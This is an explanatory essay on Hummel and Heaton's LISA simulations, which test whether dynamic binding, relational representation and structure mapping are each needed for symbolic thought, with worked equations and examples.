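# Reasoning with and without relations: what neural models limited to dynamic binding can and cannot do

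## Relations, binding and mapping: the ideas and the dispute

Relational reasoning is reasoning about how things relate to one another, such as which of two animals is larger, which event caused which, or who owes money to whom. It does not require much knowledge of the things themselves. For example, someone who learns that x is larger than y and that y is larger than z can conclude that x is larger than z without knowing what x, y and z are. Psychologists disagree about whether any other animal reasons this way, and people who build computer models of the mind disagree about what a network of neurons would need in order to do it.

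In *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, Hummel and Heaton (2025) ran 17 simulations based on LISA, a neural-style model of how people draw analogies. They removed its ability to represent relations, its ability to map one set of relations onto another, or both, and then checked which problems the remaining model could still solve. They left a more basic ability, binding, in place in every simulation. Most of the argument depends on exactly what "relation", "mapping" and "binding" mean.

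### Predicates, roles and fillers

A predicate represents a property or relation that can apply to different things. In large(lion), the predicate is "large" and the lion is its argument, the thing it applies to. "Large" is a one-place predicate because it takes one argument. In larger-than(lion, monkey), the predicate takes two arguments, so it is a multi-place predicate. Each slot of a multi-place predicate is a role, and whatever occupies the slot is the filler. Here the lion fills the role of the larger thing and the monkey fills the role of the smaller thing.

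Here, a "relation" is a multi-place predicate whose arguments are all free to vary. To pick up a glass, a person needs to know the distance between the glass and the hand, which looks like a relation, distance(glass, hand). But the second argument is always the hand. Hummel and Heaton point out that a brain could drop this constant argument and use a one-place predicate, hand-distance(glass), with the minor drawback of needing a separate set of predicates for each body part. Similarly, a cat judging whether it can walk on a shelf needs only can-walk-on(shelf), because the walker is always the cat. (Psychologists call such a possibility for action an affordance.) Much skilled behavior that looks relational to an observer may therefore need only one-place predicates. By contrast, both arguments of can-fit-inside(x, y) could be any objects in the world, so neither can be dropped.

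### The binding problem

Suppose a brain has one group of neurons for "larger", one for "smaller", one for "lion" and one for "monkey". When it registers that a lion is larger than a monkey, all four groups become active. If the monkey is real and the lion is a small toy, the same four groups become active, so knowing which groups are active isn't enough to tell which animal is larger. The brain also has to join "lion" to "larger" and "monkey" to "smaller" in the first case, and this joining is called binding. On paper, we can bind by position, writing the larger thing first inside the brackets, as in larger-than(lion, monkey). Neurons don't change position, so a brain needs another method.

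One method is conjunctive binding, which uses a dedicated unit for each combination of object and role: one for "lion as the larger thing", another for "monkey as the smaller thing", and two more for the reverse case. This removes the ambiguity about which animal is larger. However, the unit for "lion as the larger thing" has nothing in common with the unit for "lion as the smaller thing", so a system built only from such units cannot represent that the same animal appears in both.

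Dynamic binding joins a role to a filler temporarily and leaves the representation of each unchanged. The same neurons stand for the lion whether it is larger, smaller, asleep or hungry. LISA binds through timing. To represent a lion that is larger than a monkey, the neurons for "lion" and "larger" fire together, and those for "monkey" and "smaller" fire together at a different moment. To reverse the relation, "lion" fires with "smaller" and "monkey" with "larger". Long-term memory still needs conjunctive units, because patterns of firing fade.

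The cost of relying on conjunctive codes alone can be put in numbers. Holyoak and Hummel (2000), in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*, consider a popular conjunctive scheme, the tensor product, which represents a role as a list of numbers a, a filler as a list b, and their binding as every element of a multiplied by every element of b. They measure the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For tensor products, the similarities multiply:

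similarity of two bindings = cos(a, a′) × cos(b, b′)

"Lion as the larger thing" and "lion as the smaller thing" have the same filler, so their filler similarity is 1. If the two roles share no features, their role similarity is 0. When binding multiplies the feature lists for role and filler, the overall similarity is 1 × 0 = 0, even though both bindings contain the lion. Binding by synchronous firing amounts to adding the lists instead. If each list has length 1 and roles and fillers use separate neurons, the similarity is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, all of which comes from the shared lion.

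### Systematicity

The best-known argument that something must be represented the same way in whatever role it plays comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticized the neural-network models of the day. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. A traveler who memorizes a phrase book lacks it, since he can learn any one phrase without learning the next. Speakers of a language always have it, which Fodor and Pylyshyn explained by saying that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. A network with one unit for "John as the lover" and an unrelated unit for "John as the beloved" lacks systematicity, because having the first unit gives no reason to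 expect the second. They also expected animals to be systematic, so that any animal able to learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse.

### Structure mapping

Binding and relations together let a system represent a situation. To use one situation to think about another, the system also needs structure mapping, which means finding and remembering consistent one-to-one correspondences between the parts of the two situations.

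The standard example comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). Participants read a story in which a general wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large force but not small groups, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. The participants then faced a medical puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has rays that can destroy a patient's inoperable tumor. At high intensity they also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and at low intensity they harm neither the tissue nor the tumor. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions.

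| Fortress story | Tumor problem |
|---|---|
| A fortress stands in the middle of a country | A tumor lies inside a patient's body |
| A general wants to capture it with his army | A doctor wants to destroy it with rays |
| Mines would destroy a large force, and villages nearby | Strong rays would destroy healthy tissue |
| The whole army cannot use one road | Strong rays cannot follow one path |
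| The general divides the army into small groups | *To be worked out:* divide the rays into weak ones |
| He places the groups at the heads of different roads | *To be worked out:* place the weak rays around the body |
| The groups converge on the fortress together | *To be worked out:* the weak rays converge on the tumor together |

A fortress looks nothing like a tumor, but the two correspond because they fill the same role, the thing to be overcome. The fortress must correspond to the tumor in every row. The relations only need to be similar, and "capture" and "destroy" are similar enough because both are ways of overcoming something.

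Gick and Holyoak point out a flaw in even this textbook analogy. The army corresponds to the rays nearly everywhere, but in the third row the army is destroyed, while the rays do the destroying. The mismatch goes away if one describes both situations more abstractly, as cases where a direct attack at full force is impossible. So whether two situations map onto each other depends partly on how the reasoner describes them.

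Participants who had read the story tended to find the converging-rays solution if the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Without the hint, far fewer did. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* entry lists this failure to think of a relevant case among the main findings of that period's research, and adds that others later disputed such claims. Thinking of the right case and mapping it are separate steps, and we can infer little about people's ability to map a case from their failure to think of it.

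To fill in the last three rows of the table, the reasoner has to carry statements over to the tumor problem as well as map, a step called copy with substitution and generation. The reasoner copies "the general divides the army into small groups" and substitutes the doctor for the general and the rays for the army. Nothing in the tumor problem yet matches the small groups, so the reasoner generates a new element, the weak rays.

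Holyoak and Hummel give a shorter example. In one situation, Alice loves Sam, Sam loves Betty, and Alice is jealous of Betty. In another, John loves Mary, and Mary loves George. If we map John to Alice, Mary to Sam and George to Betty, and copy the remaining statement across, we infer that John is jealous of George. Without the mapping, a vague sense that the two love triangles are alike would suggest only that somebody is jealous, not who is jealous of whom.

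### What "symbolic" means here

Hummel and Heaton describe their subject as symbolic thought, in a demanding sense of the term. A symbol system combines a finite set of elements into many expressions and operates on those expressions according to their structure. Such a system makes possible role-based relational reasoning, which draws inferences from the roles things play and not from their own features, as in the inference about x, y and z at the start of this section.

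They also argue that relations change what a system can express. With only one-place predicates, they say, n elements can form at most 2ⁿ combinations, so ten elements give at most 1,024. This number grows quickly with n but is always finite. Relations can take whole statements as arguments, as in knows(Mary, larger-than(lion, monkey)), and this nesting can continue without limit. The argument is a little hasty. "It is not true that the lion used to be large" and "the lion used to be not large" differ in meaning, though both use the same elements and need only one-place predicates. The limit disappears once statements can serve as arguments, and a one-place predicate could in principle take one too.

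Other authors use "symbolic" more loosely. Holyoak and Hummel call any representation that designates something a symbol, and reserve the strict requirements for symbol *systems*. Researchers describe chimpanzees as symbol-trained when the animals have learned to use tokens, which shows that they have symbols in the loose sense but not whether they have them in the strict sense. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) found so little agreement about the word that they set it aside and examined the component abilities one by one.

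### A difference of kind or of degree

Charles Darwin held in 1871 that the mental difference between humans and other animals is "one of degree and not of kind". Most researchers who compare species have followed him, including Irene Pepperberg, whom Penn and colleagues quote as saying that decades of tests show a continuum of problem-solving ability. Penn and colleagues argue the opposite. They grant that animals remember particular events, use what they have learned flexibly, and are sensitive to relations they can perceive, such as which of two troop members dominates the other. But they deny that any animal other than a human reasons about the roles in a relation apart from the things that fill them, or about relations between relations.

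They answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's bet in the same way. They agree that an animal that can represent A dominating B can probably represent B dominating A, but only because A and B are both individuals of the right visible sort. This ability falls short of understanding that any transitive relation supports the same inference, whatever it relates.

The two sides are closer than their slogans make them sound. Penn and colleagues concede in a note that all differences in biology are ultimately matters of degree, and that gaps between living species exist largely because the intermediate forms have died out. By "discontinuity" they mean a large gap in what living species can do. This somewhat weakens the argument in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a commentary on their article, that the apparent gap is due to the extinction of our closest relatives. (An autapomorphy is a trait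 that only one lineage has.) The commentary's better point is that it is premature to trace the whole gap to a single trait. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, argues that nobody yet knows which early experiences prepare children for relational thought, and that animals given those experiences might do better. If he is right, animals' failures in the laboratory may partly reflect their upbringing.

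Hummel and Heaton side with Penn and colleagues but do not try to settle the matter. Penn and colleagues suggested that conjunctive representations might be enough to account for what animals do, whereas Hummel and Heaton credit even fruit flies with dynamic binding. Part of their evidence is that researchers have recorded synchronous firing in monkeys, cats and insects, though synchrony does not establish that a brain uses it to bind. They also cite behavior. A cat in an unfamiliar room knows at once which surfaces it can walk on, which is hard to explain if it has to learn every combination of surface and property separately.

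### The hypothesis

If cats can bind dynamically, then dynamic binding is not enough for symbolic thought, since cats do not do algebra. Hummel and Heaton propose that symbolic thought also requires the ability to combine bindings into multi-place relations and the ability to map these structures onto one another. They argue that neither of these two abilities can make up for the lack of the other, and think this may explain why symbolic thought took so long to appear. They estimate that multicellular life is roughly two billion years old and symbolic thought at most about a million. Such a long delay is less surprising if two independent changes had to occur in the same lineage than if only one was needed.

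The rival hypothesis, that either ability would be enough on its own, is reasonable. People can match "Bill killed Fred" to "Jack caused Joe to die", although the first statement has two roles and the second has three. LISA can too. If mapping tolerates such differences in structure, perhaps it would work just as well with large(lion) and small(monkey) in place of larger-than(lion, monkey). Or perhaps a system that has relations never needs to remember its mappings. As far as Hummel and Heaton knew, nobody had tested either ability in isolation.

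Their simulations compare four versions of LISA, all with dynamic binding: one with nothing more (binding-only), one with relations added, one with mapping added, and one with both. If relations and mapping can stand in for each other, the relations-only and mapping-only versions should succeed and fail on the same problems; otherwise, they should fail on different ones. None of the four versions can copy statements across by analogy, because only those with mapping could have used that ability, which would have given them an unfair advantage. The inferences are therefore far simpler than the doctor's. Each version only has to work out whether a single property, such as "can be walked on", belongs to a particular object.

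## Building the complete model: how LISA represents and compares relations

Hummel and Heaton made all four of their versions by removing parts of a single model, LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies). They used the first version of LISA, which Hummel and Holyoak (1997) introduced in *Distributed Representations of Structure*. Its design makes it easy to remove relations or mapping separately. Several later versions followed, which can also draw inferences by analogy and form general schemas from examples, but the simulations did not need these abilities.

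LISA is a network of simple units. Each unit has an activation, a number that represents how strongly a neuron or group of neurons is firing. An active unit raises or lowers the activation of the units it connects to.

### Layers of units

The table lists the units that store one statement in LISA's long-term memory, the statement that an atomic nucleus is larger than an electron.

| Layer | What one unit stands for | Units for larger-than(nucleus, electron) |
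|---|---|---|
| Proposition | A whole statement | One: larger-than(nucleus, electron) |
| Role-binding | One role joined to its filler | Two: larger+nucleus, smaller+electron |
| Predicate and object | One role, or one object | Four: larger, smaller, nucleus, electron |
| Semantic | One feature | Many, such as features for size or for kinds of matter |

Excitatory connections run in both directions between neighboring layers. LISA splits the relation "larger than" into two roles, larger and smaller, and gives each its own predicate unit, so no single unit stands for the whole relation. Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer (2008) explain the logic in *A theory of the discovery and predication of relational concepts*, which describes DORA, a successor to LISA that learns relations from examples. One can always rewrite a multi-place predicate as several one-place predicates plus something that links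 them. For example, above(ball, table) becomes higher(ball) & lower(table). In LISA, the proposition unit is the link. Without it, larger(nucleus) and smaller(electron) would be two separate facts, and nothing would record that the nucleus is larger than the electron in particular.

LISA represents each object in a situation with a single unit, however many statements mention it, and uses a new unit for the same object in a different situation. Situations have only the semantic units in common, so until LISA has compared two situations, they can affect each other only through features they share.

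In this version, the modeler chooses those features by hand. For the fortress story and the tumor problem, Hummel and Holyoak described the tumor as an object that is biological, negative and small, and the fortress as an object that is a building, military and large. Each also has one feature of its own, and the only feature they share is "object". But "can destroy" and "can capture" share four of their five features, and the doctor and the general share four of six. This lets LISA match the fortress to the tumor through the roles they fill, but the match depends on the modeler having already coded capturing as similar to destroying. Hummel and Heaton mention a newer algorithm that generates features automatically, but they used hand-coded ones because they needed exact control over how similar the objects and roles were.

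### Taking turns in working memory

Working memory holds whatever the system is processing at the moment. Suppose the statement about the nucleus enters it. To avoid the binding problem, LISA activates the two role bindings one after the other:

1. The simulation selects the proposition unit and sets its activation to 1. This excites both role-binding units.
2. The two role-binding units inhibit each other. Random noise gives one of them, say larger+nucleus, a slight edge, and it silences the other.
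3. The winner activates the units for "larger" and "nucleus", which activate their features.
4. An inhibitory unit attached to the winner builds up and shuts it down. This frees smaller+electron to take its turn, and the two then alternate.

At any moment, the active features belong to one role and its filler. Hummel and Heaton estimate that each pair's turn lasts about 12 to 25 milliseconds, corresponding to 40 to 80 cycles per second. Proposition units cycle more slowly, about 10 times per second, so the unit for the whole statement stays active while the bindings under it alternate.

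The equations behind this are short. At each time step, the activation *a* of a proposition, role-binding, predicate or object unit changes by

Δa = 0.3 N (1 − a) − φa

Here N is the unit's net input, its total excitation minus its total inhibition. The decay rate φ is 0.1 for units in the situations LISA is working on and 0.3 for units in long-term memory. With a steady net input of 1, a unit that starts at 0 rises to 0.3, then to 0.48, and levels off at 0.75, where growth and decay balance. The same input brings a unit in long-term memory only to 0.5.

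For a role-binding unit in the situation that currently has LISA's attention, the net input is

N = X − 6 ΣE − 3I + ρ

X is the input from the unit's own proposition, predicate and object units, minus some inhibition from other propositions. ΣE is the total activation of the competing role-binding units, I is the activation of the unit's own inhibitor, and ρ is a random number between −0.1 and 0.1. The factor of 6 makes it very hard for two bindings to be active together.

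The inhibitor sets the length of a turn. While its role-binding unit is active, the inhibitor's activation rises by 0.001 per step, so it takes about 100 steps to reach 0.1. It then rises quickly to 1 and ends the turn. Over about 95 more steps it falls slowly to 0.9, after which it drops quickly and the role-binding unit can compete again. Hummel and Holyoak chose these rates so that three bindings can each have a turn before any gets a second, because they expect natural statements to have at most three roles. A two-role statement runs for 600 steps, enough for each binding to have about three turns.

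LISA needs an extra rule for statements inside other statements. In knows(Mary, larger-than(nucleus, electron)), the inner statement fills the role of the thing known. If the inner bindings fired at the same time as "known", the nucleus would be bound to both "known" and "larger", and it would be unclear which role belonged to which statement. So when "known" fires, the proposition unit for the inner statement fires with it, but the role bindings beneath that unit do not. LISA processes the inner statement separately, usually right afterwards.

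### From retrieval to mapping

To compare two situations, LISA treats one as the driver and the other as the recipient. The driver is the focus of attention, and its statements become active one or a few at a time. The recipient's units receive only the driver features that are active at that moment, and they compete to match them. When larger+nucleus fires in the driver, its features partly match those of larger+star in a stored situation about planets, so the star's units become active too. In the short gaps between bindings, another inhibitory unit resets the recipient so that it can respond to the next one.

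Retrieval from long-term memory works this way, with every stored situation competing to respond. Because it relies on existing features, it favors cases that resemble the problem on the surface. Hummel and Holyoak cite a 1986 experiment by Keane that is consistent with this. Participants studied a story one to three days before they saw Duncker's tumor problem. Of those who had read about a surgeon treating a brain tumor, 88% thought of the story, compared with 12% of those who had read about the general and the fortress. Once the experimenter pointed them to their story, about 86% of both groups found the solution.

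Mapping adds one thing to retrieval, which is learning. LISA places a mapping connection between every pair of units of the same kind in the two situations, so that objects connect to objects, role bindings to role bindings, and so on. Each connection has a weight between −1 and 1, starting at 0. A recipient unit *i* then receives

N = P − C − O + μ Σ aⱼwᵢⱼ

P is the support unit *i* gets from its features and from the other units in its own statement. C is inhibition from competing units of the same kind, and O is inhibition from other statements. The last term multiplies the activation aⱼ of each driver unit *j* by the weight wᵢⱼ of its connection to *i*, then sums the results. The switch μ is 1 during mapping and 0 for situations still in long-term memory.

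LISA learns the weights by keeping a running count for each connection:

1. At each step, the count gᵢⱼ grows by aᵢ × aⱼ, so it rises only when both units are active. A second count, dᵢⱼ, grows very slowly when *i* is more active than *j*.
2. When it is time to update, LISA divides the counts by the largest gᵢⱼ on any connection of that kind, which puts them between 0 and 1.
3. To favor one-to-one correspondences, each connection into *i* loses the average of the other connections into *i*: g′ᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ − (1/m) Σ gᵢₖ, where *k* runs over the other driver units and *m* is how many of them there are.
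4. A weight that is still 0 then becomes wᵢⱼ = η(g′ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ), where the learning rate η is 0.5.

For example, suppose the driver contains the nucleus, the electron and Mary, and the recipient unit is the star. The star's unit was active together with the nucleus's unit for the equivalent of 80 full-strength steps, with the electron's for 20 and with Mary's for none. The largest count on any object connection is 100, and d is small enough to ignore.

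| Connection to the star from | Scaled count | After the one-to-one step | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 0.8 | 0.8 − (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Electron | 0.2 | 0.2 − (0.8 + 0)/2 = −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Mary | 0 | 0 − (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = −0.5 | −0.25 |

The next time the nucleus fires at full strength, the star gets a direct boost of 0.35 on top of whatever it gets through shared features. (The main text of the article describes a matching penalty on the nucleus's connections to other recipient objects, but the equations in the appendix cover only connections into the star.)

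These weights let LISA use relations to choose between matches that features alone can't decide. Hummel and Holyoak (2003) give an example in *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally-plausible Cognitive Architecture*. In the driver, Tom loves Sally and Tom bought a Honda. In the recipient, Mike loves Emily, Mike bought a Mazda and Bill bought a Toyota. A Honda is about as similar to a Mazda as to a Toyota, so the purchases alone don't determine which car the Honda corresponds to. But if "Tom loves Sally" fires first, it activates "Mike loves Emily" and LISA learns a positive connection from Tom to Mike. When "Tom bought a Honda" fires next, that connection gives Mike an advantage over Bill, and the Honda maps to the Mazda. If the purchase fires first, LISA has not yet learned that connection.

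Order therefore matters for LISA, which led to a prediction about people. Hummel and Holyoak report in a later overview, *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally Plausible Cognitive Architecture*, that both LISA and human participants mapped more accurately when they processed connected statements together. The prediction came before the data, so it is better evidence than a fit to known results. They also damaged LISA to imitate patients with degeneration of the frontal or temporal lobes. Weakening both inhibition and the rapid learning of mapping connections reproduced the frontal patients' errors on analogies, and destroying connections between roles and their features imitated the temporal patients' loss of knowledge. These matches are weaker evidence because the modelers knew the patients' errors when they chose what to damage.

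LISA can map statements with different numbers of roles because it matches features and ignores an argument's position. For example, it can match taller-than(Chris, Dean) to the separate facts tall(Abe) and short(Bill). Hummel and Holyoak find it compelling that people would do the same, but they say this rests on thought experiments rather than direct evidence.

### How many bindings fit at once

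Bindings stay separate by taking turns firing, but only a few fit in the available time. If each group of neurons fires once every 25 milliseconds, with timing precise to within 4 to 6 milliseconds, about four to six groups can fire in one cycle without overlapping. In a later overview, Hummel and Holyoak use this calculation to estimate that human working memory holds four to six role bindings, or roughly two to three statements.

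This calculation fits four to six bindings into 25 milliseconds, but Hummel and Heaton allow 12 to 25 milliseconds for a single turn, so four to six turns would take 48 to 150 milliseconds. The slower rhythm of the proposition units would give a similar limit, since 100 milliseconds has room for four turns of 25 milliseconds or eight of 12. The number depends on which rhythm one picks, so I would treat "four to six" as a rough estimate.

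Whatever the exact number, a limit of this kind means that LISA has to process a large analogy in small pieces. If it can keep only two bindings apart, it can't reliably represent a relation with three roles, such as "Mary gave John flowers". If it can keep five apart, it can process that statement together with "John loves Mary" before updating its mapping weights, but with a limit of three it has to update them between the two statements. Statements that LISA processes together do not constrain each other's mappings, because the weights change only afterwards.

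Hummel and Holyoak illustrate the effect with a puzzle about matching three boys to three dogs, and the boys' traits to the dogs' traits. Bill is smart and tall, Steve is smart, and Tom is timid and tall. Rover is hungry and friendly, Fido is hungry, and Blackie is frisky and friendly. The only consistent answer matches Bill with Rover, Steve with Fido and Tom with Blackie, and smart with hungry, tall with friendly and timid with frisky. LISA can't reliably find it, because the features don't indicate which items correspond and LISA lacks the capacity to consider together all the facts needed to settle the answer. Yet it produces sensible mappings between the 1991 Gulf crisis and the Second World War, with about 100 statements on each side, because there the features help at every step.

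The later overview says that college students can't reliably solve the boys-and-dogs puzzle either, but the 1997 article reports that six of eight students got every correspondence right within three minutes. Hummel and Holyoak say people solve it like a logic puzzle, noticing that Steve and Fido have only one trait each and then testing guesses. That seems plausible, but they base it on informal observation.

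### Does the brain bind by synchrony?

In 1997, Hummel and Holyoak called the idea that brains bind by synchrony controversial. They cited recordings of synchrony in the visual cortex and during processing that depends on the frontal cortex, but also a 1992 study by Tovee and Rolls that found no evident oscillations in the temporal visual cortex of primates looking at static images.

The recordings from monkeys, cats and insects that Hummel and Heaton cite don't settle whether the brain uses synchronized firing to bind roles to objects, because neurons that receive the same input tend to fire together whether or not the rest of the brain uses that timing. The insect recordings come largely from the sense of smell, where the brain may need to combine many signals into one odor but has no roles to assign. Better evidence would come from an animal that sees A larger than B and later B larger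 than A. If the brain does bind this way, the same neurons should be active both times, and only which of them fire together should change. Disrupting that timing without changing how much the neurons fire should make the animal confuse the two situations.

Even a result like that would leave two problems. A downstream neuron receives thousands of inputs and would have to detect coincidences a few milliseconds wide. Synchrony also marks a binding without explaining how the brain worked out what to bind. LISA avoids the second problem because its role-binding units already store which role goes with which object, and in the 1997 equations all synchrony in the driver starts from these units. Hummel and Holyoak suggest that a brain could first bind a new pair by timing, and create a dedicated unit only if it needs to remember the pair.

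They also say they are committed to dynamic binding but not to synchrony. On their account, any mechanism will do if it can mark which units belong together without changing how active those units are, because activation already carries other information. They expect any such mechanism to have a limited number of marks. One network they mention uses imaginary numbers to mark the units. In DORA, a role and its filler can fire in close succession instead of at the same instant.

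I think this defense works for most of what the simulations show. In LISA, only one binding is active at a time and the recipient responds to whatever is active, so it matters very little whether a turn lasts 20 milliseconds or half a second. A brain that attended to one pair at a time and made those neurons fire faster would reach much the same result more slowly, even though it would mark the pair by activity instead of timing. But the estimate of working memory would no longer hold, because it depends directly on the speed and precision of the firing.

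### Tensor products and coarse coding

Researchers who doubt that timing does the binding usually turn to conjunctive codes. The best developed is the tensor product, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. The previous section compared single tensor bindings, but a tensor product can also hold a whole statement. Imagine a grid of units with a row for each feature of a role and a column for each feature of a filler. Let "larger" be the list (1, 0) and "smaller" the list (0, 1). Let the lion have a mane and fur, and let the monkey have fur and climb trees. To represent larger-than(lion, monkey), multiply each role by its filler and add the results:

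| | Mane | Fur | Climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top row holds the lion and the bottom row the monkey, and swapping the animals would swap the rows. Both bindings are present at once, so the network doesn't have to alternate between them. The drawback, as Holyoak and Hummel pointed out, is that a lion in the top row and a lion in the bottom row have no active units in common.

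Changing "smaller" to (0.6, 0.8) makes the roles overlap, giving "smaller" and "larger" a cosine of 0.6. The two lion bindings then also have a similarity of 0.6. But if the network multiplies the grid by "larger" to retrieve what is larger, it gets the lion vector plus 0.6 times the monkey vector. Hummel and Holyoak argue that, in general, a conjunctive code gets worse at keeping bindings distinct to the same degree that it gets better at preserving similarity.

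The trade-off is slightly less strict than that. Multiplying the grid by (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly the lion, because the monkey's contribution cancels out. But this makes the network more sensitive to noise. Random errors in the grid grow by a quarter in this example, and they more than double if the roles have a cosine of 0.9. The grid therefore still contains the information about the lion, and the question is whether a brain has to keep a role-free representation of the lion active all along or can compute one when it needs it. Hummel and Holyoak's mechanism requires the representation to stay active, but their similarity argument does not rule out computing it on demand.

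The other common complaint is that the grid is too large. With 100 features for roles and 100 for fillers, it needs 10,000 units. If a two-argument relation has one dimension for each argument and another for the relation itself, each with 100 features, the number rises to a million.

Coarse coding needs far fewer units. Each unit responds to many combinations of role and object, and only the pattern across units identifies a particular one. With 100 roles and 100 objects there are 10,000 combinations, which 14 on-off units could in principle tell apart, since they can form 16,384 patterns. A statement with two bindings presents two combinations at once, and telling apart the nearly 50 million possible pairs would take at least 26 units. But the pattern for "lion as the larger thing" still need not resemble the pattern for "lion as the smaller thing", and patterns that do overlap are easier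 to confuse when several are active.

LISA also uses a conjunctive code, in its role-binding units. Hummel and Holyoak acknowledge in their 2003 overview that these units break the rule that roles and fillers should be independent, since "larger" bound to a lion and "larger" bound to a star need different units. The layers below represent roles and fillers independently.

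## Removing relations and mapping from the model

Two changes to LISA produce all four models that Hummel and Heaton compared. One sets a number to zero, and the other changes how the modeler writes certain facts. The rest of the model, including the turn-taking that binds roles to objects, stays the same.

### Turning off mapping

Hummel and Heaton removed mapping by setting LISA's learning rate for mapping weights to 0 instead of the default 0.9. These weights then stay at 0, so units in one situation can affect units in the other only through the features they share.

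Without mapping, the model still finds the best match for whatever is firing at the moment, but it keeps no record of that match. If a fact about a table is firing in one situation, the units for a shelf may win the competition in the other, and the table corresponds to the shelf for that moment. When the next fact about the table fires, the competition starts again, and the table may match a vase instead.

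Anyone repeating the procedure could confuse two parameters. Hummel and Heaton call the learning rate μ, but in Hummel and Holyoak's 1997 equations the learning rate is η, with a value of 0.5, and μ is the switch that lets the mapping weights influence the recipient. Setting either η or μ to 0 has the same effect on the units, so confusing them changes only the models with mapping. In the earlier example of the nucleus and the star, a learning rate of 0.9 would give a weight of 0.63 instead of 0.35.

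### Replacing relations

To remove relations, Hummel and Heaton rewrote each two-place predicate as two one-place predicates. For example, larger-than(x, y) becomes large(x) and small(y). "Large" has the same features as the first role of larger-than, and "small" has the same features as the second. A model without relations therefore has as much information about x and y individually as a model with them.

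What it lacks is the shared proposition unit, since each binding now has one of its own. This matters on both sides of a comparison:

- In the driver, a relation keeps its two bindings alternating for as long as it is active. Two one-place statements fire one after the other, and in the 1997 algorithm the recipient's activations return to zero between statements.
- In the recipient, the proposition unit for a relation collects support from both of its bindings and passes support back to each. If one object fits its role well, the other object benefits too. Without the shared unit, a good match for one object does nothing for the other.

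Making each change or leaving it out gives four models.

| Model | Learning rate for mapping | How it stores "the toy is smaller than the box" |
|---|---|---|
| Binding-only | 0 | small(toy), large(box) |
| Relations-only | 0 | smaller-than(toy, box) |
| Mapping-only | 0.9 | small(toy), large(box) |
| Relations-and-mapping | 0.9 | smaller-than(toy, box) |

### The four tasks

Hummel and Heaton gave every model the same four kinds of task. They named each task after the simplest model they expected to solve it, which makes tasks and models easy to confuse, so the task names below come from the examples instead.

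| Task | What the model has to work out | Remembered example | Needed besides binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Whether a cat can walk on a table | A shelf it could walk on | Nothing |
| Stacking | Whether a toy can go on top of a box | A mouse smaller than a breadbox | Relations |
| Stick | Whether a chimpanzee can use a stick to get termites | A stick of similar shape but another color | Mapping |
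| Coffee maker | Whether to pour water into the tank of an unfamiliar machine | A familiar machine with its parts arranged differently | Relations and mapping |

Each task involves a situation called Perception, which represents what the animal or person is looking at, and one called Memory, which represents a similar situation from the past. The modelers wrote the statements that make up both situations by hand, so LISA does no visual processing. Perception is always the driver and Memory the recipient.

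The question is always whether an affordance belongs to one object in Perception, the critical object. The affordance is a single feature, such as "can be walked on". At the start, only a predicate or role in Memory has this feature. Perception also contains a second object that should not receive the feature. In the surface task, the critical object is the table and the other object is a bowl. Memory contains the shelf and a vase.

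A successful run of the surface task goes like this:

1. The simulation activates large-flat(table) in Perception. The features of "large-flat" fire together with a feature that only the table has.
2. These features excite the units in Memory, which compete to respond. The shelf's predicate shares four features with the active one and the vase's predicate shares one, so the shelf's units win.
3. The winning units activate their own features, which include "can be walked on".
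4. "Can be walked on" is now firing at the same moments as the table's own feature, which binds the two, so the model has inferred that the cat can walk on the table.

To see whether this happened, Hummel and Heaton used virtual electrodes to plot the activation of four feature units over time. The units represent the affordance, its opposite (such as "cannot be walked on"), and one identifying feature each for the critical object and the other object. The model succeeds if the critical object's feature rises and falls with the affordance and out of step with the opposite. It fails if the affordance fires out of step with the critical object's feature or in step with the other object's. Hummel and Heaton judge success or failure from the plots and give no numerical threshold.

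Each statement in Perception normally fires once. The exception is the mapping-only model on the stacking task, where the two statements fire in order and then fire again, so that the model can use on the second pass whatever it learned on the first. The schedule for the stick task is less clear, because Hummel and Heaton describe firing each statement once but in their discussion attribute the successes to a second firing. They have posted their code on the Open Science Framework, where anyone repeating the stick task can check the schedule.

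### The seventeenth simulation

Running four models on four tasks gives 16 simulations. There is a 17th because a model can lack relations in two ways on the stacking task.

Hummel and Heaton call one version the Cat. It has never perceived relations between objects, so it has none in Memory and stores small(mouse) and large(breadbox) as separate facts. They named the other version after Balint's syndrome, which is caused by damage to both parietal lobes. People with the syndrome cannot see more than one object at a time, so they have trouble seeing how objects relate, but they may remember relations they saw before the damage. The Balint's model therefore has smaller-than(mouse, breadbox) in Memory, but only small(toy) and large(box) in Perception.

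The Cat and Balint's versions both count as binding-only models because neither learns mappings. Hummel and Heaton put the Balint's version in that group for convenience and do not claim that patients with Balint's syndrome cannot map. The two versions performed alike on the stacking task, so they ran only the Cat version on the coffee-maker task.

It is unclear whether the mapping-only model ran with one kind of Memory or both. The total of 17 simulations implies one, though Hummel and Heaton do not specify which. The captions of the feature tables for the stacking task, however, list both versions under this model as well, which would make 18.

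### Controls

The controls are meant to ensure that a model can solve a task only by using the ability being tested. Neural networks can exploit any feature that happens to predict the right answer, even a single pixel in an image, so Hummel and Heaton made the objects' features useless for finding the answer. In the surface task, each object has one feature that marks it as an object and one that is unique to it. The table shares exactly one feature with the shelf and one with the vase, so comparing the objects always ends in a tie.

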